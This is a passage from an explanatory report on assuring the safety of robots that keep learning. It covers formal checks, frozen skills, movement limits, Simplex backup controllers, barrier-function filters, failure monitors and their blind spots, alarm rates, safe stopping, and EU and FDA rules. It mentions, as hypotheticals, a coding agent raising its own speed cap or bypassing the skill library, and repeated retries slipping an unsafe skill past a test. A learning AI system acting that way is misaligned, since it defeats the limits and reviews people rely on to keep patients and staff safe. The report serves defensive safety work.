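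The proof is reliable only if the model behind it is accurate. If the camera misses a clear liquid in the container, the program will pour while still obeying the rule. The method also works less well for a large learned policy, where the relevant facts are spread across millions of pixels and weights. Proving that a program follows a narrow rule is still realistic. Nguyen and colleagues consider it impractical to demand proof that a change is beneficial, a requirement in some early theoretical work on self-improving machines.

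They also suggest adapting ShieldAgent, a program that turns written safety rules into checks on another agent's actions and catches about 90% of violations. A robot version could apply safety standards to proposed updates. It would still miss some violations, and it could enforce a rule about mixing cleaning products only if someone had written one.

SkillHarness attaches conditions to each skill instead. A skill carries a record of what worked, lessons from failures, and guards based on past rule violations, such as a requirement to confirm consent before submitting someone's data. Chen and colleagues report that this reduced the share of unsafe skills their computer-use agents learned by 57.1% compared with existing methods, while task success improved by 19% on average. But a language model decides whether a guard's condition holds, so the guards don't prove that a skill is safe. They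 also come only from risks the system has already detected, so a robot that had never mixed two cleaning products would have no guard against doing so.

### The case for frozen skills

Developers can also let a robot gain skills while keeping each skill fixed during use. Bai and colleagues did this by freezing each skill before its qualifying exam. Evidence from an exam or a physical trial then still applies to the skill, as long as the robot and its surroundings stay the same. An improved skill is treated as a new version and gets its own exam.

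The researchers obtained seven frozen skills this way. Five met the targets on the first draft and cost $4.29 to $8.22 each. Including the 13 attempts that failed, the average was $55 per skill. These figures cover the model that wrote the skills but not trials on a physical robot. Running a skill through an inexpensive language model cost less than a tenth of a cent per attempt. By comparison, Bai and colleagues cite $5.73 for EmbodiedEvo, a system in which GPT-6 Astra reasons throughout every attempt.

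The exam required 95% success and no safety stops, and the second requirement was harder to meet. On three tasks, no skill passed in 18 attempts, and giving the agent 150 practice layouts didn't help. An exam that required only 95% success would probably have passed some of these skills. The researchers calculated that even a skill that succeeded in all 100 exam runs without a safety stop could still have a safety-stop rate of up to 3.6%, so a hospital would need far more trials before using the skill near staff.

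Freezing still allows improvement. In all eight comparisons, an agent that revised the previous version of a skill produced a better one than an agent that started from scratch. The revision was better in only five of eight comparisons with the best of several fresh attempts. Revision also helps reviewers, who can read a list of edits instead of a whole new program.

A hospital that allows only frozen skills on its robot would still need to control how the robot combines them. If one frozen skill opens bottles and another pours, a planner that keeps learning can combine the two without changing either file. The hospital can freeze the planner as well, or have the update gate treat every new combination that has its own hazards as a new skill.

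## Watching and limiting the robot at work

An update can pass every check and still give the robot an ability that nobody noticed. Once the new version is in control, the owner has to rely on limits and monitors. A limit, such as a cap on speed, applies no matter what the robot has learned, because it works the same way for every task. A runtime monitor, a program that watches the robot at work and raises an alarm or stops it, can act only after it detects a problem.

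### Limits on force, speed and workspace

A force limit caps how hard the arm can push, often by capping the current in its motors. A speed limit reduces the energy of a collision, which grows with the square of the speed. If the moving part of an arm weighs 4 kg, it carries 0.5 J at 0.5 m/s and 2 J at 1 m/s. A workspace limit stops the gripper or the wheels at a boundary, such as the edge of a walkway.

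Workspace limits probably help most against abilities that nobody knows about. If the supply-room robot can't enter the pharmacy, it can't open pill bottles there, even if it has learned how. It could still open any that someone left in the supply room.

These limits should run on a controller that the robot's own software can't edit. Otherwise, a coding agent might raise the speed cap to make a task work. Qin and colleagues similarly keep rule checks, human override and the audit log in a layer outside the agent that plans the robot's work.

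### A backup controller that takes over

Qin and colleagues also cite Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A capable but unproven controller runs the robot while a simple, verified one stands by. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the robot reaches a state from which it could no longer recover the robot.

Suppose the arm is moving towards a shelf at 1 m/s, the switch checks its position ten times a second, and the backup controller brakes at 2 m/s². The arm can travel 0.1 m between checks and another

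$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{1^2}{2\times 2} = 0.25\ \text{m}$$

while braking, so the switch has to act at least 0.35 m from the shelf.

Simplex suits a learning robot because the safety argument depends on the switch and the backup controller, so the manufacturer can replace the learned policy every night without repeating that argument. But a new ability can make the backup unsafe even though nobody has changed it. Braking at 2 m/s² is fine when the robot is carrying a sealed box of gloves, but a robot that has learned to carry open bottles would spill disinfectant every time the backup took over.

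### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A safety filter changes the policy's command only as much as necessary. Engineers often build one on a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which measures how much margin the robot has left in state $x$. The margin is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For every command $u$, the filter requires

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. Among the commands that satisfy this inequality, the filter chooses the one closest to what the policy wanted.

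Take an arm moving straight towards a person at speed $v$. The distance between them is $d$, and the arm must stay at least 0.2 m away, so $h = d - 0.2$. If the person stands still, $\dot h = -v$, and the inequality becomes

$$v \le \alpha\,(d-0.2)$$

With $\alpha = 2$ per second and a policy that asks for 0.5 m/s, the filter gives these results:

| Distance to the person | Margin | Highest speed allowed | Speed after the filter |
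|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m | 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.40 m | 0.20 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the person walks towards the arm at 0.6 m/s when they are 0.4 m apart, the highest speed allowed becomes $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ m/s, so the arm has to back away. If a shelf behind it makes that impossible, no command satisfies the inequality, and the filter can no longer keep the person safe.

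The choice of $\alpha$ depends on how hard the arm can brake. An arm that always moves at the highest allowed speed has to slow down at a rate of $\alpha v$. At 1 m/s, that is 2 m/s² with $\alpha = 2$ and 5 m/s² with $\alpha = 5$. With $\alpha = 5$, the arm could still be moving at 1 m/s with only 0.2 m of margin.

A filter that measures distance from the gripper, like other limits measured there, ignores the length of any tool the robot holds. If the robot points a 0.4 m stick at a person 0.7 m from the gripper, the filter allows 1.0 m/s, but the tip is 0.3 m from the person, where the highest safe speed is 0.2 m/s.

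### Hazards that movement limits miss

None of these limits would stop the robot from mixing bleach and descaler, putting a used needle in a clean tray or leaving a vaccine that needs refrigeration on a shelf. These actions are dangerous because of what the robot does with particular objects, and the filter measures only how the robot moves.

To add such a hazard to the filter, an engineer would need a number for $h$ that sensors can measure reliably, such as distance. But the robot estimates whether a bottle contains bleach by using a perception model to read the label.

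Instead, the engineer could block any combination of action, object and place that has no entry in the test record. This would prevent the robot from opening the disinfectant bottle, however it had learned to do so. But it would also stop the robot whenever a supplier changed the glove box, and it would fail if the robot mistook bleach for glass cleaner. Unlike limits on movement, protection against these hazards therefore depends on recognising objects and actions correctly.

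### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting failure

Some monitors measure how much the camera images differ from those in earlier successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) does this with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on familiar images. On unfamiliar images, the two networks' outputs differ.

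The FIPER monitor combines a check for unfamiliar images with a measure of the policy's uncertainty. The policy generates many possible movements for the same moment, and FIPER measures how clearly they fall into distinct groups. A confident policy can still produce two groups, for example if it could pass an obstacle on the left or the right. FIPER raises an alarm only if, over a short period, the images are unfamiliar and the movements are uncertain.

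A monitor also needs a threshold for each score, which developers often choose using conformal prediction. Suppose they set the threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs. If the next successful run is of the same kind, it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. Reducing that chance to 1 in 100 would take 99 runs. These odds may not hold for a new kind of run.

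*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a policy trained on the same data in different orders. The copies mostly agree when the data clearly determine what to do, but may disagree when the data leave a gap.

These policies start from random numbers and adjust them in $N$ small steps until they describe a movement. In simplified notation, the disagreement for an observation $o$ is

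$$u(o)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\lVert v_1(x_\ell,o)-v_2(x_\ell,o)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the partly formed movement at step $\ell$, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the adjustments the two copies would make to it. The weight $s_\ell$ rises from 0 towards 1, so later steps, when the movement is nearly formed, count more. In the real-robot tests, running both copies made each decision about 53% slower. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) explores a way to estimate uncertainty from a single trained policy.

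The monitors' results depend heavily on the setting:

| Monitor | Test | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, sensitive threshold | Five tasks, three of them simulated | 91% | 35% |
| FIPER, stricter threshold | The same five tasks | 72% | 16% |
| Two policy copies | Simulated tasks with changes such as new lighting and camera angles | 92% | 34% |
| Two policy copies | Three tasks on a real arm | 60% | 13% |
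| logpZO, which looks only for unfamiliar images | The same three real tasks | 90% | 51% |

Averages also hide differences between tasks. On the real arm, comparing two copies caught 86% of failures at putting a bowl on a plate, but only 30% at putting a Lego brick in a drawer and closing it.

Other monitors read the internal activations of a vision-language-action model. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, found that simple probes of these activations matched or outperformed monitors that use a separate vision-language model. *ReAP* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

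In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a probe works on skills missing from its training. They trained it on what happens before a failure, because an alarm is too late once the robot has dropped a bottle. They scored the probe by the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. An alarm that went off at random at the start of a run would score 20%.

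In simulation, the probe scored 67.8% on familiar skills and 39.0% on new ones. On a real robot, it scored 47.6% on familiar tasks and 25.8% on new ones, which is not much better than chance. A failure monitor may therefore be least reliable when a robot uses a skill it has just acquired.

Podolinsky and colleagues also set thresholds to keep both false alarms and missed failures within chosen bounds. Depending on the target, the method gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments. This is useful because the owner learns before deployment that the monitor can't meet the target. In the other experiments, both bounds held on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the bound on false alarms held in only 40% to 86% of them.

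### The Munich robot that stops when unsure

The Technical University of Munich's November 2026 press release *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* describes a robot that stops and waits for a person when it is uncertain what to do. Researchers led by Ralf Römer and Angela Schoellig then work through the movement with the robot and retrain it on the situations where it was uncertain. According to the release, this reduces the amount of training by up to 20%. Each new movement is stored in its own adapter, a small add-on to the model, so that learning it doesn't overwrite earlier movements.

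The release says that robots can keep learning this way without putting people at risk, but gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The closest published evidence probably comes from a method that Römer and Schoellig worked on, which compares two copies of a policy. It missed 40% of failures on a real robot arm. A robot can also be confident but wrong, and then it won't stop.

Retraining also changes when the robot stops. Suppose it stops in front of a disinfectant bottle, and a researcher teaches it to open the bottle. Next time, it will probably open the bottle without stopping, as intended, but then no stop will alert people to the new skill. Someone has to test the skill and add it to the record before the robot uses it alone.

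### Why an untested success raises no alarm

A failure monitor raises no alarm when an untested action succeeds, which is the main difficulty for an assessor looking for capability expansion. Podolinsky and colleagues label every moment of a successful run as normal, whatever the robot did. FIPER counts an alarm as a mistake if the robot copes with an unfamiliar situation. This is a sensible way to avoid needless stops, but the assessor wants to know about those successes.

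Practice can make FIPER less likely to raise an alarm. A robot that has practised opening bottles may generate almost the same movement every time. FIPER would then measure low uncertainty and raise no alarm, even if the images were unfamiliar.

A detector that responds only to unfamiliar images would not solve this. In the real-arm tests, two such detectors flagged 51% and 60% of successful runs, often because the researchers had put fruit or a pan in the background. Such a detector could also miss new actions in familiar surroundings. For example, if a bottle has stood on the same shelf for months, the scene looks normal until the robot starts to unscrew the cap.

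A monitor that keeps learning has a further problem. Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE*, use small networks to tell whether a task is new to a policy. Each network learns to reconstruct the policy's internal features for one task, and a large reconstruction error means that the features are unfamiliar. CLARE converts the error $e$ into a score, using the network's usual error $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$:

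$$z=\frac{e-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If the scores from all the existing networks exceed a threshold, CLARE adds an adapter for the new task. Suppose the threshold is 3, and opening a bottle scores 5, 7 and 9 with the three existing networks. CLARE then trains another network on opening bottles. The next bottle will score close to 0 with that network, so the task is now familiar.

CLARE uses these scores to manage its adapters and choose among them, which is reasonable, but as a safety alarm the same mechanism would warn about a new skill once and then accept it. Podolinsky and colleagues note that their probe trains in under seven seconds, so developers could retrain it whenever the policy changes. But if the retraining data included successful runs of an unapproved skill, the probe would learn to treat them as normal.

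The owner can avoid this by keeping a frozen monitor that has learned only from tasks in the tested envelope. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a precedent, Reflective Test-Time Planning, which changes how a robot chooses actions but keeps the external evaluator fixed. If the monitor is a probe that reads the activations of a changing policy, it also needs a frozen copy of the model that supplies them, because the same picture may produce different activations after an update. Running this copy takes more computing power.

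### Comparing a log with the test record

A log can reveal an untested success because software can compare each action with the test record regardless of the outcome. Part of one morning's log might look like this:

| Time | Action | Object | Place | Matching test entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Put in cart | Sealed box of gloves | Supply room | Yes |
| 09:40 | Put in cart | Sealed box of gloves | Ward 3 | None for this place |
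| 10:02 | Open | Disinfectant bottle | Supply room | None for this action |
| 10:05 | New program | Unidentified bottle | Supply room | None |

All four actions may have succeeded without reaching a force or speed limit. A fuller log would also include the software version, any tool in the gripper, the request that led to the action, and each command the robot sent to another system. (The law may require some of these records as well.)

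Operators can detect changes in the robot's movements by logging how often the safety filter steps in. If the filter slowed the arm in 4% of actions during testing and now slows it in 10%, the robot is moving differently, even if its list of skills looks the same.

Logs work best for robots with named skills. For a vision-language-action model, the log may contain only an instruction and a stream of movements, so software has to work out from the video what the robot did. The log also has to include calls to basic functions, since a coding agent can bypass the skill library. Even a named action can hide a change of method, such as a new way of gripping a pot. If the robot's actions are compared with what it was tested on only after it acts, the comparison can only prevent a repeat.

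### How many alarms are real

Suppose a group of hospitals has 50 supply-room robots, each of which performs 200 actions a day. Of those 10,000 actions, five fall outside the tested envelope. A monitor detects 95% of the five and raises a false alarm for 1% of the others:

$$5\times0.95=4.75 \qquad\qquad 9{,}995\times0.01\approx100$$

The staff get about 105 alarms a day, of which about five are real. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule for the same calculation. With $\pi$ as the share of actions outside the envelope, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

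$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}=\frac{0.0005\times0.95}{0.0005\times0.95+0.9995\times0.01}\approx4.5\%$$

In their experiments, the guaranteed share was between 58% and 71%. Failures in those experiments were far more common than five in 10,000, so an owner can't expect the same share at work.

If each alarm takes two minutes to review, 105 alarms a day take three and a half hours. That is manageable for 50 robots, but it assumes a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is optimistic. At the 13% measured on a real robot arm, staff would get about 1,300 alarms a day and need 43 hours to review them, more than five people's full-time work. With so many false alarms, reviewers would probably start dismissing alarms without looking.

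Raising the threshold reduces the staff's workload, but the monitor misses more untested actions. Suppose a higher threshold detects 80% of the untested actions with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Staff would get about 14 alarms a day, four of them real. The monitor would miss one untested action a day instead of one every four days.

Setting the threshold according to the possible harm is better. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 actions involve chemicals, medicines, sharp objects or heat, including two of the five untested ones. For these 200, the owner could accept a false-alarm rate of 5% in return for 99% detection, and use the stricter setting for everything else. Staff would get about 24 alarms a day, four or five of them real, and would have time to examine each one. The monitor would rarely miss untested actions in the high-risk group.

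Grouping similar alarms saves more time. If 40 alarms come from the same new glove box, an assessor can examine the box once and add an entry for it. Silencing the alarms would be quicker, but the box would go unassessed.

### Stopping safely

The usual response to a real alarm is to stop the robot. The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to do this: cutting the power immediately, braking under power and then cutting it, or braking under power and leaving it on. The right choice depends on what the robot is doing. If it freezes while tilting a bottle, it keeps pouring. If its gripper has closed on someone's sleeve, holding still keeps that person trapped. A mobile robot that stops in a doorway may block a hospital bed.

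A humanoid needs power to stay upright. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared ways of falling and found that setting the force in every joint to zero produced the highest accelerations and joint forces, with impact peaks above 400 N. An emergency stop that cuts the power could therefore itself cause an injury.

In *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a small network monitors the robot's tilt and joints. When it detects a fall that the robot can no longer prevent, a second policy takes over to make the fall safer. The network learned in training to recognise the last 100 milliseconds before impact. The arrangement resembles Simplex, except that the backup controller is a learned policy.

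On a Unitree G1 humanoid, SafeFall reduced peak contact forces by 68.3% and peak joint torques by 78.4% compared with unprotected falls, and prevented 99.3% of collisions involving vulnerable parts. These results measure damage to the robot. Training penalised impacts to the head and hands most heavily and to the torso much less, so the robot may protect its hands by landing on its torso, even if a patient is underneath. Most people also can't get out of the way in a tenth of a second. A humanoid that has time should sit or kneel before it shuts down.

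### Falling back, asking for help and rolling back

A fallback lets the robot finish more safely. For example, a robot holding an open bottle might turn it upright, put it down and return to approved skills. Engineers need to test the fallback from the middle of each new task, since one that works for sealed boxes may not work with an open bottle.

If the robot is safe but uncertain, it can ask a person for help. *RECALL* (2026) describes two ways to decide when to ask. KnowNo applies conformal prediction to the planner's choices, while INSIGHT uses the probabilities that a vision-language-action model assigns as it generates an action. Asking too often wastes people's time, and *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures the trade-off between successes and requests for help. Its method, which learns to estimate uncertainty about actions, achieved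 more successes with fewer requests than a method based on how different the scene looked.

A robot won't ask a person before acting if it is confident, so any action without an entry in the test record should also trigger a request. The person needs to see the object, the instruction and the missing entry, because a prompt that says only "Continue?" gives them very little information. If nobody answers, the robot should leave the task undone.

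Rollback, when it works, stops an unapproved version from acting again. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, about one attempt in five failed. Rollback can't remove gas from a room, take back a dose of medicine or cancel an order that has already shipped. If the robot has shared the skill, every other copy must be rolled back too. The old version may also return to a room that the new one has rearranged, or to a ward where the nurses have stopped checking the disinfectant level.

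## When the law requires a new assessment

A hospital can decide how strictly to test updates and monitor its robot, but product-safety law sets a minimum. In Europe, much of that minimum will soon come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a phrase it doesn't define.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow a directive from 2006. The original text gave the date as 14 January, but a correction changed it a few days after publication, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Some official summaries still give the earlier date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change the January date.

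The regulation exempts household appliances covered by certain other EU laws on electrical and radio equipment. A supply-room robot clearly isn't a household appliance, but the maker of a home humanoid might argue that its product is.

### Which machines need an outside assessor

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves and then attach the CE marking, which declares that the product meets EU requirements. Six categories need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. Two of the six involve learning. The first is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to provide a safety function, and the second is machines with a built-in system of this kind. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in system.

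A second list includes saws and presses. Their manufacturers can avoid a notified body by fully applying harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to meet its requirements. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that manufacturers of learning safety systems don't have that option.

A safety function is a protective measure whose failure could increase a risk, such as stopping the arm when someone comes too close. If the supply-room robot's skills keep evolving but its safety stop is conventional, with a laser scanner and fixed software, the learning parts provide no safety function. The manufacturer can therefore do the assessment itself, even if the robot might later learn to open bleach.

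The answer changes if the hazard analysis counts a learned behaviour as a protective measure, such as the robot pausing when someone reaches for the same shelf or its planner refusing to combine cleaning products. A learned system is then providing a safety function, and the manufacturer probably needs a notified body. This is a good reason to use fixed software for protection, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to leave learned behaviour out of the hazard analysis while still depending on it.

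### What the law requires of a robot that keeps learning

Annex III of the European Union's regulation sets the safety requirements for all machines, whoever assesses them. Several apply specifically to self-evolving behaviour, and these also cover robots with a conventional safety stop.

Before selling the robot, the manufacturer must assess the hazards it can foresee from the "intended evolution" of the robot's behaviour. For example, if the robot learns to handle new objects by practising, the manufacturer should consider what happens when the robot practises with bottles. The manufacturer doesn't have to predict every skill, but the regulation doesn't specify how much it must foresee.

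The control system must also keep the robot within its "defined task and movement space". This is close to a legal ban on capability expansion, since a robot approved for moving sealed boxes shouldn't open a bottle at all. But the manufacturer defines the task, and the rule protects less when the definition is broad. If the manufacturer writes "assists staff with supplies", the definition could cover opening bottles and even mixing cleaners.

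Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. For the supply-room robot, that would cover the scanner's decision to stop the arm, but probably not the planner's decision to pour bleach into descaler, because the planner isn't a safety system. A separate rule requires a log of software interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, kept for five years after each upload.

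It must be possible to correct the robot at all times to keep it safe. The robot must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A coding agent that raised the arm's speed cap to finish a task sooner would break this rule.

### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

Most learned systems in machines stop learning before anyone buys them. It is unclear whether their behaviour still counts as self-evolving.

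In *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025), the testing and certification company Intertek argues that it does, because a trained network can respond unpredictably to new situations even with fixed parameters. Intertek therefore attributes the danger to learned behaviour in general. The law firm Gowling WLG takes a similar view in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) and expects any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function to need a notified body.

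The history of the law gives this broad reading some support. In its *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021), the European Commission worried about whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale. That problem exists for frozen models too.

The wording seems to favour a narrower reading, in which only systems that keep learning in use count. The regulation refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and the term "self-evolving" would be redundant if all machine learning were self-evolving. "Intended evolution" during a machine's lifecycle also sounds like change after sale. By contrast, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats adaptation as optional. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) show that its definition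 covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Lawmakers could have made adaptation optional in the Machinery Regulation too, but they didn't.

The two readings lead to different results mainly for frozen systems:

| Robot | If only continued learning counts | If any machine learning counts |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional safety stop, evolving skills | Self-assessment, with the special rules for self-evolving behaviour | The same |
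| Conventional safety stop, frozen learned skills | Self-assessment, without the special rules | Self-assessment, with the special rules |
| Safety stop triggered by a frozen learned detector | Learning alone doesn't require a notified body | Notified body for the detector |
| Safety stop triggered by a detector that keeps learning | Notified body for the detector | The same |

The dispute makes no difference to the supply-room robot with a conventional stop. On either reading, its behaviour is self-evolving because it keeps learning, but it needs no notified body because its learning provides no safety function. The dispute matters much more to a company that sells a frozen camera system for detecting people.

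The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, and IBF Solutions expects the guide in the fourth quarter of 2026. Its drafting groups are working on safety functions and substantial modification, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*. The guide may favour one reading, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. A manufacturer with a safety component that was trained and then frozen would be sensible to plan for assessment by a notified body, because discovering the need after launch would be expensive.

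### When a change becomes a substantial modification

A robot needs a new conformity assessment if it is substantially modified after sale. Under the European Union's definition, a physical or digital change counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

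The last condition excludes many of the dangers that a learning robot could create:

| Change to the supply-room robot | New hazard or greater risk | Remedy | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns to open bleach bottles, which nobody planned | Spills and toxic gas | Store bleach and acids in separate rooms | Probably not |
| It learns to lift heavy boxes from a high shelf, which nobody planned | The robot could tip over | Add a counterweight | Probably |
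| The hospital fits a longer gripper that the manufacturer didn't foresee | The arm reaches people farther away | Add a second scanner and connect it to the safety stop | Probably |
| It learns to carry another kind of sealed box, as the manufacturer planned | Little or none | None | No |

The outcome in the bleach example could change if the hospital instead added a device that recognises chemical bottles and stops the arm through the safety controller. That might count as a new protective device that changes the safety control system, which could make the skill a substantial modification. Whether the same skill required a new assessment would then depend on how each hospital dealt with the danger.

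In 2021, the European Commission reported that some national authorities wanted a simpler test. They thought any software update should lead to a new assessment and CE marking if it affected safety and the manufacturer's original risk assessment had not foreseen it. That test would have covered the bottle skill. The final definition is much narrower, so manufacturers do not have to reassess a machine after every patch.

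A change can break the law even if it isn't a substantial modification. If the robot opens a container of bleach when its defined task is moving sealed boxes, its control system has failed a requirement that applied from the day of sale. The manufacturer then has to correct the robot, even though the new skill didn't require a new assessment.

The regulation also treats whoever carries out a substantial modification as the manufacturer, who must then assess the robot again. It is clear enough who that is when a hospital installs a new gripper, but less clear when the robot teaches itself, because the regulation assigns this role to a person or a company. The most likely candidate is the company that runs the learning system, but a hospital that chose the practice tasks might also qualify. A family that modifies its own robot for its own use doesn't take on the manufacturer's duties, so it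 could teach the robot to use the oven without arranging a new assessment.

### Changes that the manufacturer plans in advance

Instead of requiring a new assessment for each new skill, regulators can approve certain changes before they happen.

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

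This rule no longer applies directly to machinery. In July 2026, the European Union moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's annex for laws subject to only a few of the Act's provisions. The Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and incident reporting. Article 43 isn't among the rules they must reflect, so its exemption for planned changes may not carry over. The Machinery Regulation has its own exemption for changes "foreseen or planned" by the manufacturer, but it doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be.

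The new requirements may not apply to the supply-room robot. An AI system built into a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs third-party assessment. A robot with a conventional stop and evolving skills would probably not need that assessment, even if a mistake by its planner could poison someone. A surgical robot is different because medical devices remain directly under the AI Act. The Act's rules for high-risk AI in such products start on 2 August 2028.

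The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for medical devices. In 2022 Congress gave it the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software. Once a plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

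An FDA plan has three parts. The first describes each change, and the guidance recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The second is a protocol that covers the data, retraining, tests, pass marks, and how updates reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer can't use a plan to turn a heart monitor into a device that diagnoses strokes.

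### Which skills the hospital could approve in advance

A robot that carries gloves probably isn't a medical device, so it wouldn't need an FDA plan. But its manufacturer could write a similar plan and use it to decide which updates can pass the update gate without a full review. This approach depends mainly on whether someone can describe the hazards and set a pass mark before the skill exists.

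| Future change | Approve in advance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a joint's zero position by up to one degree in total | Yes | The limit is measurable, and assessors can test both ends of it |
| Carrying new kinds of sealed box weighing up to 1 kg | Yes | The hazards are the same as for the boxes already tested |
| Working in another storeroom | Only if it meets a written description | A narrower aisle or a sloping floor would bring new hazards |
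| Opening one named brand of disinfectant in a holder | Possibly | Assessors can test for spills, but they also have to check which old skills assume closed bottles |
| Pouring any liquid into any container | No | The danger depends on which substances meet |
| Using whatever object is nearby as a tool | No | Nobody can list the objects or their hazards |
| Learning tasks that the robot sets itself | No | The plan would have to approve skills that nobody has described |
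| Replacing the base model | No | The new model could change every skill, so all the tests need repeating |

For a new sealed box, the protocol might require 300 trials without an unsafe event, a repeat of the tests with a person at the shelf, and a working rollback.

The protocol should also limit how many times the robot can try to pass. If the robot produces ten versions with an unsafe rate of 1%, each has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 clean trials, and the chance that at least one passes is

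$$1-(1-0.049)^{10}\approx 40\%$$

A robot that can revise its skills overnight could get an unsafe version through a sound test by trying enough times. The plan could allow two attempts and then require a person to investigate.

Approving changes in advance works best for improvements and small extensions. It does little for the most surprising new abilities, because a manufacturer that could describe them precisely could already have tested for them. The approved plan still helps with those abilities because anything outside it automatically goes to a full review.

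### Robot standards and learning after certification

Standards usually provide the detail that laws leave out. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If the standard does not cover continued learning, the manufacturer cannot presume that the machine meets the requirements for hazards that learning creates.

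ISO 10218:2025 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the applications and work cells built around it. The standard addresses hazards and controls such as stopping, speed, force and safe distances, but it has no procedure for recertifying a robot that has taught itself a new skill. It applies only to industrial settings, so it doesn't cover a hospital storeroom, although an assessor could use many of its tests there.

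ISO 25785-1, still a working draft in 2025, is meant for industrial robots that have to balance actively, including humanoids. It addresses stability, which older standards handle poorly. Solving this problem would still leave open what to do when a humanoid learns a new skill, such as climbing a ladder.

China's industry ministry set up a standards committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI in 2025, and a framework followed in early 2026. The framework includes a part on safety and ethics, and it organises the standards that committees are to write, including some on training and deploying models. It doesn't itself determine when a robot needs another test after learning something.

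Guidance on machine learning is more developed. IBF Solutions lists ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report on machine learning and machine safety, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI and functional safety. A draft revision of EN ISO 12100, the basic standard for assessing machine risks, also addresses unintended self-developing behaviour. That revision may matter most for learning robots, because it would bring such behaviour into the risk assessment that every manufacturer has to do, whereas the technical reports are only guidance.

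### What manufacturers and regulators want

Manufacturers mostly object to cost and duplication. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, expects the new high-risk categories to raise the cost of third-party assessment, though most products can still avoid it. Manufacturers also complained that a machine with AI could fall under both the AI Act and machinery law, with overlapping paperwork. They largely got what they wanted in the omnibus. Frequent reassessment would also delay safety fixes for a learning robot.

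Regulators have argued that a single assessment before sale is no longer enough. The European Commission wanted to replace the 2006 directive partly because software updates can change a machine's behaviour after sale. EU lawmakers say that moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope shouldn't reduce protection. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says that the aim of this change is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

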